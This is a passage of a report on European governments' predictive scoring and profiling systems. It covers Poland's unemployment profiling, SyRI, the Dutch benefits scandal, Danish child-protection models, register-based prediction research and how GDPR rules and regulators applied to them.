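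The judgment came on 6 June 2018, twelve days after the GDPR began to apply. According to the official English text, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the ruling was unanimous and kept the defective provision in force for 12 months after publication. This gave parliament until June 2019 to write a proper legal framework. In a separate order, the Tribunal notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the profiling procedure.

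Parliament could have repaired the defect the Tribunal found by putting the questions, the scoring method and a right to correction into the act. Poland instead withdrew profiling, which the government apparently no longer thought worth repairing. In its explanatory note to the amending bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the government gave the ruling as the reason. Flaszyńska (2020) also attributes the withdrawal mainly to the ruling, but mentions an evaluation carried out in job centres as a second influence.

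### How SyRI produced a risk report

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It grew out of earlier experiments with linked files. In the Waterproof project, launched in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, such pilots ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis, and parliament eventually passed a law to provide one without meaningful debate.

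The Hague District Court's judgment on that law, *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020), describes projects in which two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration and a benefits agency, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for them. The law allowed them to supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education funding, fines and whether a person had health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data outside the list.

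1. A separate agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, merged the files and replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes.
2. Its software checked the coded records against a risk model. By the government's account, each indicator carried a number of points, with more points for less probable indicators, and a case that reached a preset threshold became a "potential hit".
3. The agency restored the identities behind the hits and sent all the related data to the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, whose analysts decided which cases deserved investigation.
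4. The minister issued a risk report on each case selected, which told the participating bodies that a named person or company was worth investigating.

The government gave only a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, or two claimants who lived together but were registered at different addresses.

A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law required the minister to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but not to inform the people whose data SyRI processed or those named in a report. A person might therefore never know about a report unless they asked for access to the register.

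### Why the SyRI law failed

Several civil society organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims listed in the article, such as the country's economic wellbeing.

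The Hague District Court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud was a serious problem, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also held that the government did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and that using risk profiles to supervise benefits does not in itself violate Article 8.

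The law failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It assured the court that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The court could not check this. For the purposes of the case, it accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining, but noted that the law would have permitted both.

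Because of the secrecy, people named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people who were never flagged could not find out whether the authorities had processed their data properly.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, and the law provided no way to check whether the model avoided this. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The analysts' review of each hit was not a sufficient safeguard, because their method for the final selection was also secret.

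The court's other main objection was that nobody independent examined a project as a whole before it began. Each participating body assessed only whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had carried out one impact assessment for the law, before the GDPR applied, and none for the individual projects. There had been only about five projects since the law took effect, and the court did not see why the government could not have assessed each one.

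On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI provisions were not binding on the organisations that had sued or the people they represent. It left in place public bodies' general power to share data to combat fraud, and it refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called the ruling a strong precedent in a statement carried by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Its formal authority is limited, because it is a first-instance court's judgment on one country's law. The government did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed it.

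### What the SyRI court decided about Article 22

Both sides agreed that SyRI involved profiling as the GDPR defines it, but they disagreed about whether a risk report was an automated decision. The organisations argued that it was, because analysts who only removed false positives did not provide meaningful human intervention. The government denied that a report was an automated decision and argued that, even if it was, the conditions for an exception were met.

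The Hague District Court held that a risk report is not aimed at any legal effect but does affect the person in a similarly significant way. The report could stay on file for two years, several agencies could use it, and it could reach the police. The court reached this conclusion even though a report did not always lead to an investigation and no agency could base a sanction on it alone. In Helbing's view, the effects of automated pre-selection are usually too slight for Article 22 to apply. The ruling is an argument against extending that view to fraud investigations.

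The court expressly left open whether a risk report met the GDPR's definition of an automated individual decision and, if so, whether an exception applied. It considered these questions irrelevant to Article 8 and later declined to examine any of the specific GDPR provisions the organisations had invoked. It used its finding that a risk report had a significant effect only to assess how seriously SyRI interfered with private life. The judgment is therefore a precedent on how seriously a risk report affects people, but not on how much human review is enough.

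The court also left open whether the SyRI law was clear and foreseeable enough to be a proper legal basis. The Polish statute contained too little about data. The Dutch rules were fairly detailed about data and procedure, but they failed because the risk model was secret and they lacked independent checks.

### The childcare benefits model and the fraud blacklist

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scoring model was only one of the causes. Much of the harm came from a strict reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost a family its benefit for the whole year.

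The tax administration's risk classification model scored applications for the benefit, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's supervisory authority, investigated and reported in July 2020 on three unlawful uses of nationality data:

- The tax administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. In May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people.
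- It had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model.
- It had used nationality in searches for organised fraud.

The regulator found that using nationality in the model and in the fraud searches was discriminatory. An office may need to know an applicant's nationality to decide entitlement to a benefit, but the regulator found that it was not necessary for estimating the risk of fraud. Nationality is not one of the special categories in Article 9, so the findings rested on the GDPR's general requirements that processing be lawful and fair. In December 2021 the regulator announced a fine of €2.75 million against the Minister of Finance, who is the controller for the tax administration.

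The second decision concerned the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV, a database in which tax officials recorded signs of possible fraud. It was a blacklist rather than a predictive score, but it could have similar effects. The tax administration used it from 2013 until February 2020. It listed about 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it. Some had trouble getting a payment arrangement for their debts because of an unproven suspicion.

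In April 2022 the regulator announced a fine of €3.7 million for six violations, the largest it had imposed until then. The largest part, €1 million, was for processing the data without a legal basis. The rest was for failing to define the purpose in advance, keeping inaccurate entries, storing data for too long, poor security and consulting the internal data protection officer too late about the impact assessment.

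Neither fine was for breaching Article 22, and both came after the practices had ended. The tax administration stopped using nationality in the model in 2018 and closed the FSV two years before the second decision.

### Does the pattern hold?

The four government scores were stopped because of missing legislation, secrecy or unequal treatment more often than because of Article 22. They come from only two countries, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and there are reasons not to infer that Article 22 would have failed.

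The choice of legal route partly explains why courts made few findings under Article 22 of the GDPR. A constitutional court compares a statute with the constitution, and the organisations that challenged SyRI confirmed at the hearing that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights was the core of their case. Judges also tend to stop once they have found a defect sufficient to decide the case. Because the Hague court decided the SyRI case under Article 8, it did not have to make most of the findings that Article 22 requires.

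The rules also overlap, because a vague statute without safeguards can violate both Article 22 and a constitution. The Polish inspector's objection rested partly on this point. But the remedies differ. A parliament can supply a missing legal basis, and it can add requirements for disclosure and independent review to a law like the one on SyRI. It could not have made the discriminatory use of nationality lawful simply by authorising it.

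Some rulings did object to automation itself. The nearest Polish example is a judgment of 29 September 2016 by the administrative court in Poznań, which Trybunał Konstytucyjny discusses. A job centre had refused a woman a grant to continue her education because it had put her in profile III four months earlier. The court annulled the refusal and held that profiling the unemployed must not be automated or rest solely on a one-off survey. It told the authorities to assess her needs and abilities as a whole, give her a new profile and reconsider the grant. However, the court relied on an authority's ordinary duty to establish all the facts of a case, together with the rules on updating profiles. This fits Wolswinkel's finding that administrative courts fall back on general principles when no specific legislation covers automated decisions.

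Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, came closer to applying Article 22 in December 2019, in a case about software that assigned teachers to posts. It cited the article for the principle that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision that seriously affects someone. The software did not predict anything about the teachers, and they won largely because nobody could explain how it had reached its results. Article 22 also featured in the dispute over the Austrian regulator's ban on AMAS in 2020.

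## When research on population registers is exempt, 2018 to 2026

Dutch researchers may link many of the kinds of records that SyRI linked, including tax, work, benefits, education and housing records, for the whole population. The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research and statistics if researchers protect the people in the files. These exceptions do not cover Article 22, and they stop applying when someone uses a result to treat a particular person differently.

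### What researchers may do with government records

Suppose a university wants to study long-term unemployment by linking job-seeker files, tax records and hospital diagnoses. Research is a new purpose for these records, but under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR the university does not have to meet the usual compatibility test if the Article 89 safeguards are in place. Article 5(1)(e) also lets researchers keep identifiable data for longer than the original purpose required.

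The university still needs a legal basis under Article 6. The main guidance is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The EDPB thinks researchers can often rely on the basis for the original collection, such as a task in the public interest. That may not work if the original basis was consent or a legal obligation, because the study may go beyond what the person agreed to or what the statute required. The EDPB also advises against relying on consent if there is any doubt that people can give it freely, and gives the unemployed as one example.

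The university also needs an exception under Article 9 to use the hospital diagnoses. The research exception, Article 9(2)(j), requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. The EDPB lists Section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act as an example. That section also generally forbids using the data later for anything except research or statistics.

Article 89(1) requires safeguards whatever the legal basis. Researchers must use anonymous data if these are good enough for the study. Anonymous data are rarely good enough for register studies, because researchers have to recognise the same person from year to year, so they usually work with pseudonymised records. The EDPB accepts directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. It also suggests safeguards such as ethical review, secure computing environments and penalties for trying to re-identify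 people.

People in the files may also have weaker rights. Under Article 89(2), EU or national law may limit the rights of access (Article 15), correction (Article 16), restriction of processing (Article 18) and objection (Article 21). A right may be limited only if it is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and only as far as necessary. Under the GDPR itself, researchers who obtain records from an office need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort, and they can refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the study.

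Researchers find it harder to justify refusing a deletion request when their dataset is very large. According to the EDPB, removing one person from such a dataset may not seriously harm the study, whereas each person may matter in a small one. Researchers have a better case for refusing if they are studying trends over many years and receive the request before they finish.

Article 89(2) lists the rights that EU or national law may limit for research, and Article 22 is not among them. Recital 156 mentions more rights but also leaves out automated decisions. A state could restrict Article 22 through a law under Article 23, but that power has its own conditions, and a project does not meet them just by being research. Most studies need no exemption from Article 22, because they end in a publication and involve no decisions about individuals. But if an experiment uses a computer alone to decide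 who gets a training place, the office running it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

### The limit in Recital 162

Recital 162, in the official text on EUR-Lex, requires statistical results to be aggregate data and bars their use "in support of" decisions about a particular person. This condition covers more decisions than Article 22. If a caseworker looks at a score and then genuinely makes up her own mind, Article 22 does not apply, but the score has still supported a decision about one person, so its purpose is not statistical.

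The GDPR has no equally plain sentence about scientific research, and research can properly affect the people it studies, as a clinical trial does. The limit has to be pieced together from several provisions:

- Article 5(1)(b) does not favour the reuse of research data for other purposes, and the EDPB expects a compatibility test in that case.
- Under Article 89(4), if the same processing serves research and another purpose, the limits on people's rights apply only to the research.
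- Under Recital 159, if a research result gives reason for further measures in a person's interest, the general rules of the GDPR apply to those measures.

Recital 159 mainly concerns health findings, but its reasoning also applies to an employment office that wants to help people a study has identified as at risk. Offering that help is not research, even if it is well meant.

Fitting a model to old register files may therefore be research, but applying the model to a named job seeker so that an office can treat her differently is not research, whether the office offers or refuses her a course.

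Governments can still base policy on research, which Recital 157 encourages. If a study finds that a course works best for people over fifty, parliament can open the course to everyone over fifty. Caseworkers then apply a rule about age without calculating anything from the study. The position is less clear if a ministry turns the study's weights into a points table for caseworkers. Read literally, Recital 162 excludes this from statistics, since the weights are a statistical result and caseworkers use them to support decisions about individuals. This applies even though those individuals were not in the study, because the recital refers to "any" particular person.

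Recital 162 does not prohibit the points table, because it is only a recital. But it makes it hard for an office to describe training a model as statistics if the office plans to score its clients with that model. The office would then have to justify the training as part of its own work, under the ordinary rules on legal basis and compatible purposes.

### Which projects count as research

Recital 159 asks for a broad reading of scientific research that includes applied research, technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB accepts this but wants the research to be genuine, and it gives six factors for judging that:

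1. The researchers follow a systematic method.
2. They keep to the ethical standards of their field.
3. They aim for verifiable results, share them and open their methods to criticism.
4. They are qualified, and free to choose their questions and publish their findings.
5. They aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing.
6. The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

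A project that meets all six criteria counts as research unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a project misses any of them, the controller has to show why it should still count.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer analyses its online customers to improve its marketing. The company's own marketing staff do the work, nobody publishes the results and the only aim is commercial, so this is not research. An employment office whose own analysts build an unpublished model for its caseworkers is in a similar position. Unlike the retailer, it has a public aim, but it would struggle to show that its work is independent and open to criticism. A university partner could help with both, if the university chose its own methods and could publish an unwelcome result.

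In another example, a public agency has a statutory task of making pupils' records available to researchers. Qualified researchers apply with a detailed plan, work on coded records through a remote connection and can download only aggregate data. They need ethical approval for sensitive records, such as those on pupils' mental wellbeing. The EDPB accepts that managing such a database is itself research.

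EDPB (2026) announced the adoption of these draft guidelines on 16 April, and the public consultation ended on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines*. No final version appears to have followed by early December. The Digital Omnibus may add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR itself, but Science Europe was still asking for changes ahead of negotiations in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026.

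### Coded records and the SRB ruling

Pseudonymised records are personal data for whoever holds the key. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether they are also personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025) traces the case to the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The EU's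 General Court annulled that finding in 2023, but the Court of Justice set aside that judgment on 4 September 2025.

Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, a law firm's analysis, quotes the central point that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". They are personal for a recipient if it could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use. The original controller's duties do not depend on whether the recipient can do so. According to De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'*, the SRB had to be open with people about the transfer even if the recipient could not identify them. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR.

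A coded register file could therefore be personal data for the statistics office that holds the key and anonymous for a visiting research team. But the team should not assume the file is anonymous, because a detailed row can identify someone even without a name. Its argument would be stronger if it could work only inside a closed system and could not bring in other data for comparison. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) also assess each recipient separately. These guidelines too are a draft, and were open for comment until 30 October 2026.

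The ruling has a limited effect on predictive scores. If the university computes a score of 62% for record 81734 and sends it to an employment office that can match the record number to a client, the score is personal data for the office, even if the university never learns who the client is. The office identifies her in order to act on the score.

### Passing a trained model to an agency

The university could instead send only the model. In the earlier example of a score for long-term unemployment, the model was a starting value and three weights. If the university had fitted it to a million coded records, it could publish those four numbers without disclosing anyone's data. A large neural network needs more care because it can memorise unusual details from its training records, so sharing the model may disclose personal data.

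When the employment office enters a current client's details into the model, it starts new processing for its own purpose. This is profiling, and the office needs its own legal basis, probably an impact assessment, and an exception under Article 22(2) if it bases a decision solely on the score. The research exemption does not cover this use, because Article 89 applies to processing for a particular purpose, not to software.

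The employment office is normally the controller for this new use. In a comparable medical example from the EDPB, hospitals and a pharmaceutical company study lymphoma together. When the company later develops a product alone, it is solely responsible for the processing in that project. A university might share responsibility if it helped the office choose its cut-off and decide what happens to people above it, because it would be helping to determine the purpose.

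It also matters when the university and the office agree on the transfer. A study still counts as research if the office adopts its published model years later. But if the two institutions planned from the start to score clients, the training served two purposes, and the research concessions cover only the research. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by promising participants that the results will not be used to affect them directly or indirectly, one of the safeguards the EDPB suggests outside medical research.

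### What models trained on registers can predict

The best-known register model is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) presented in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They used Danish records from 2008 to 2015 on the work, income, residence and health of about 6 million people. They turned each entry, such as a salary payment or a diagnosis, into a short sequence of codes with a date and the person's age. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, to fill in hidden codes and to tell whether events were in the right order.

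The team next trained life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the alternatives, which were life tables, logistic regression and older kinds of neural network. A score of 0.41 shows a real pattern in the records, but many individual predictions were still wrong, so Savcisens and colleagues were generous in concluding that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". They also used the model to predict answers to four questions about extraversion. It did better than a recurrent neural network on all four, though the difference was statistically significant on only two.

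*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a larger and more competitive test in the Netherlands. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The target population was all 5.9 million Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020. In the register part, 12 teams could use records from 1995 onward on income, education, work, benefits, housing and family networks. They trained their models on about 4 million people, and the organisers tested the predictions on about a million others whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

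The organisers ranked the models by F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of people with a new child whom the model identified, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that were right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model cannot score well by flagging everybody or almost nobody. The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. A logistic regression on a few basic facts, such as age, partnership and existing children, scored 0.19.

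The winning model used a well-established method that combines many decision trees. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both adapted to the Dutch records, each scored 0.57. More data would probably not have helped much, because the best model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training records. The teams built these models between July and October 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. However, all five of the best models missed 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests that the records lacked important information about those people.

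Newer projects use language models more directly. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes turning Swedish records into written life histories, partly to get around inconsistent coding, so that ready-made language models could predict who would move house. *LifeSentence* (2026) applies a similar idea to long-running panel data instead of registers. The life histories generated by its model reproduced the gender wage gap and the loss of earnings after motherhood, although nobody had programmed in those links. This is useful for studying inequality, but an agency that used such a model to decide whom to train could give women fewer places because women have earned less in the past.

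### The access rules behind these studies

Statistics Netherlands, which manages the Dutch registers, gives access only for scientific purposes and only to vetted researchers at authorised institutions. The PreFer organisers left out prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs because they were too sensitive. Teams worked remotely in a secure environment and submitted their register predictions only once. Sivak and colleagues could publish a chart of which individual survey respondents were hard to predict, but not an equivalent chart for the register, because the teams could not export any values for individuals.

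Unlike the Dutch teams, the Danish team had data on health diagnoses. Statistics Denmark likewise gives authorised institutions remote access to coded records but does not let them take individual records away. Section 10 of the Danish act also bars any use of such data other than for research or statistics.

Under rules like these, a model can produce a prediction for each of a million people without any office learning the individual predictions. PreFer arguably still involved profiling, but Article 22 did not apply because nobody made a decision.

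### From a population to one person

Applied to 1,000 people typical of the Dutch register, the best PreFer model would give roughly these results:

| | Had a child | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a child | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| Model predicted no child | 54 | 771 | 825 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The model's predictions are correct for 867 people, or 87%. That is only slightly better than predicting "no child" for everyone, which would be correct 85% of the time because only 15% of people had a child.

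A municipality planning nursery places could still use the model, because it needs only a total and the mistakes partly cancel out. The model predicts that 175 people will have a child, and 150 do. But an employment office makes decisions about individuals, and if it refused a long course to everyone the model flagged, it would turn away 79 people who were not going to have a child in that period. This would be a bad policy even without the problem of sex discrimination.

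Better models could reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, the intention to have a child and biological chance affected who had a child. Chance determined how quickly couples conceived, whether a pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed. Even a model that had all the relevant facts reached an F1 of only 0.88 to 0.96, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The highest F1 possible in a real population is probably lower, because the simulation left out chance events such as losing a job or meeting a partner.

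The register model's score of 0.59 is far below that ceiling, probably in part because government records do not show what people want. In the other part of PreFer, teams used a survey that asked people whether they intended to have children. The best survey model reached an F1 of 0.76, although it was trained on fewer than 1,000 cases with known outcomes. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a larger share of the survey respondents had a child. But when the organisers tested both models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. Much of its advantage came from the questions about intentions. A caseworker could also ask these questions, though a job seeker might have good reason not to answer.

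## How regulators have dealt with pilots and research projects, 2018 to 2026

The predictions in the Danish and Dutch register studies stayed inside secure systems, where no caseworker could act on them. Some public bodies, however, tried models on current cases or prepared to do so, and many called the work a pilot or a research project. The GDPR relaxes some rules for research but has no special rules for pilots. Regulators learned of one project from a doctor's tip-off and of another through an invitation from the agency running it. Some projects stopped without an order from a regulator.

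### Assessing the risk before a pilot starts

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This applies to trials on real clients as well as to permanent systems. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out how it will address those risks. Where appropriate, it should also ask those people or their representatives for their views.

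In the invented example of the employment office, the model wrongly flags 170 people in every 1,000 at a cut-off of 35%, and the assessment could begin with them. If the office plans to refuse flagged people a course, it needs to protect those wrongly flagged, for example by holding an interview before any refusal.

If a high risk would remain despite such measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen if the case is complex, and it can use any of its powers, including the power to ban the processing. Under Article 36(5), a country may also require public bodies to get authorisation first for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. That would resemble the French act of 1978, which made ministries ask CNIL for an opinion before they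 set up a file.

Prior consultation seems to be rare, at least in Austria. The Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, recorded no consultations under Article 36 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). It received 1,855 data breach reports that year, so controllers evidently knew how to contact it. They may have reduced every high risk to an acceptable level, but controllers judge the remaining risk themselves, and an office that wants to start its pilot on time has a reason to underestimate it.

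### Advice, orders and erasure

A public body can also ask for help before it is sure that a project is lawful. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator works through the legal questions with the organisation developing the system. Norway's regulator set one up in 2020 and takes about four projects a year (Paul and Åm, 2025, *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*). Denmark's sandbox is free for companies and public authorities, according to the Danish regulator's report on an insurance project (Datatilsynet, *Dokumentassistent som støtteværktøj i forsikringssager*).

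Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists the regulator's corrective powers. A warning is the mildest and the best suited to a pilot, because it concerns processing that the controller has only planned. Once processing has begun, the regulator can reprimand the controller, order changes, limit the processing or ban it, as Austria's authority did with AMAS in 2020. It can also fine the controller or order it to erase data.

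Erasure is harder to apply to a trained model. If an office deletes its training records, it still has the weights it calculated from them and can go on scoring people. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that a regulator might in some cases order the erasure of the model itself.

In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a regulator need not impose a fine or use any other corrective power if this is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate for remedying the breach and enforcing the GDPR. The case concerned a German savings bank whose employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. A regulator could therefore take no corrective action over a pilot if the office had already stopped it and put things right, though the regulator would still have to make sure that the breach did not continue.

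### Which public bodies can be fined

Article 83(7) lets countries exempt public bodies from fines, and they have used this power differently. Austria's data protection act bars fines on public authorities, so none of the 58 fines that the Datenschutzbehörde imposed in 2025, worth about €145,000 in total, could fall on a ministry. The Dutch regulator fined the Minister of Finance over the tax administration's blacklist. Norway also fines public bodies. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues fine and orders to Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration*, the country's regulator fined its welfare agency in March 2024 over poor data security. Denmark's regulator cannot impose fines itself. It reports the controller to the police and proposes an amount, and a court decides.

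It is not always clear who counts as a public body. Case C-458/25 began in July 2019, when a father complained about an online survey of pupils' wellbeing at a Belgian school run by a private non-profit association with public subsidies. The Belgian regulator found four breaches, including having no legal basis and collecting too much data, and fined the association €2,000, which it later reduced to €1,000. The association claimed the exemption from fines that Article 221(2) of Belgium's data protection law gives public bodies. The dispute went back and forth between two Belgian courts until one referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

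Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advises the Court, said in an opinion on 10 September 2026 that Belgium cannot use its exemption to protect a privately run association of this kind (Rijo, 2026, *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*). The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when Rijo's article appeared on 29 September.

Private associations also provide much of Europe's social care. If the Court agrees with the Advocate General, a charity that scored its clients could be fined even in a country that exempts ministries from fines for doing the same thing. The exemption covers only fines, so a regulator can still ban an exempt ministry's processing, which may matter more than a fine to the people being scored.

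### Gladsaxe's search for vulnerable children

In 2016, staff in Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality of about 70,000 people, noticed that they often did not recognise children in difficulty until the age of 8 to 12, although separate departments had seen signs earlier. The municipality wanted to combine these signs. The fullest account is Kristensen's *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* (2022), which draws on the municipality's documents and 13 interviews with its politicians, managers and staff. It covers dates and intentions well but gives less space to the project's critics.

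The team chose 44 possible risk indicators for children aged up to six, such as support from the municipality's educational psychologists. It planned to train a decision tree on the records of every child of that age in Gladsaxe, comparing children already known to be vulnerable with the rest. A decision tree sorts people into groups using a series of questions, and the team chose it because staff could follow the steps. A social worker would review each flag from the model, then either delete it or ask the family for consent to open a case.

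This consent would have come too late to justify the screening, because the municipality would already have linked the family's records and estimated the child's risk before a social worker called. It therefore needed a law that allowed the linking.

Gladsaxe belonged to a scheme that let selected municipalities ask for exemptions from national legislation, and in September 2017 its council voted 24 to 1 to apply for one. The ministry refused in December but said it would try to meet the request through the new data protection act. Parliament passed the act in May 2018 without the permission Gladsaxe wanted. Gladsaxe kept developing the model and began talks with another ministry.

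By then the project had become a national controversy. The government had cited it in its March 2018 plan for deprived neighbourhoods, and newspapers compared it to surveillance in China and East Germany. Some reports described a points system for families, which Kristensen calls a misunderstanding. In December 2018 thieves took four computers from the town hall, one holding a spreadsheet of about 20,000 people's identity numbers. A party in the governing coalition withdrew its support, and in January 2019 the municipality halted the project before finishing the model.

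The Danish regulator acted against Gladsaxe over the stolen data. It reported the municipality to the police and proposed a fine of 100,000 kroner for inadequate security, according to NJORD Law Firm's *Første GDPR-bøder på vej til kommuner*. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether a municipality may predict which children will need help. The failed attempts to change the law are better evidence on that question, because they show the ministry and the municipality both thought the existing law was not enough.

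### The Danish child-protection tool

In another Danish project, researchers built a tool called Decision Support to help social workers assess notifications of concern about children, and tried it on 208 real cases in Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. Anyone who works with children in Denmark may have to notify the municipality of a concern, and a social worker must make a first assessment within 24 hours. Municipalities received 138,088 such notifications in 2019.

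Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the formula through a freedom of information request, which makes their independent audit, *Failing Our Youngest*, unusually informative. The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015, supplied by Statistics Denmark. They started with almost 300 variables and kept nine, including the child's age, the number of recent notifications, certain types of notification and earlier placements outside the home.

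The formula adds a weighted term for each variable to a starting value of 0.1175. Each term has the form:

weight × (the child's value − the average value) ÷ the standard deviation

Age has a weight of 0.0541, an average of 9.63 years and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values vary) of 4.83 years, so each extra year adds about 0.011 to the result. An ordinary notification (a report that something is wrong) in the past 90 days adds about 0.044 through the two variables that count notifications. Being four years older therefore raises the score about as much as a new notification.

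The program then converted the result into a score from 1 to 10. The developers set the limits so that each score covered a tenth of their predictions. A score of 10 meant that a child was in the highest tenth of notified children, but a busy social worker could easily read it as near-certain danger.

Hansen and colleagues put invented children through the formula:

| Invented child | Result of the formula | Score shown |
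|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, no notification or earlier history | 0.155 | 8 |
| Aged 12, one notification, for example for missing school | 0.143 | 7 |
| Newborn, one notification of a parent's substance abuse | 0.111 | 6 |

The example of the 17-year-old is artificial, since the office would only score a child if someone had raised a concern. But age had the same effect in the pilot. The tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The social worker had scored the child 9 and did not change her score. In another case, a social worker raised her score for a 16-year-old from 4 to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Social workers changed their scores in 21% of cases.

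The model's definition of maltreatment was also doubtful. The developers counted a child as maltreated if the municipality placed the child outside the home, began a preventive measure or received another serious notification within six months. A preventive measure could be practical help for the family. The model was therefore partly predicting what social workers would do, and if a high score led them to intervene, the intervention would make the prediction look correct.

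The auditors could not inspect the training data or the code, so they could not measure how often the tool was wrong in practice. An earlier version had an AUC of about 0.75, meaning that it had about a 75% chance of ranking a randomly chosen child with the outcome above one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The auditors expected the true figure to be lower because the developers had standardised the data before separating the training and test records, which let some information leak between them, but they could not estimate how much lower. Their evidence on age is much firmer because anyone can check it with the formula.

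During the pilot, nobody told parents or children that a model had assessed their case, and they could not opt out. According to the project's documents, the tool would be unusable if it depended on parents' consent. But the GDPR treats consent and notice separately, so a municipality with a statutory duty may not need consent but normally still has to tell people how it uses their data.

The developers planned to continue. Aarhus University's legal review *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol* (June 2022) mentions a second pilot followed by a randomised trial. It describes the model as a fixed formula that no longer contains any training data. A municipality would still need its own legal basis for entering a named child's details. Hansen and colleagues report that further pilots were on hold because independent lawyers doubted that testing the tool on real cases was lawful.

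Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to develop profiling models for child protection, and found that none reached full implementation. The organisers cancelled, paused or substantially changed every one.

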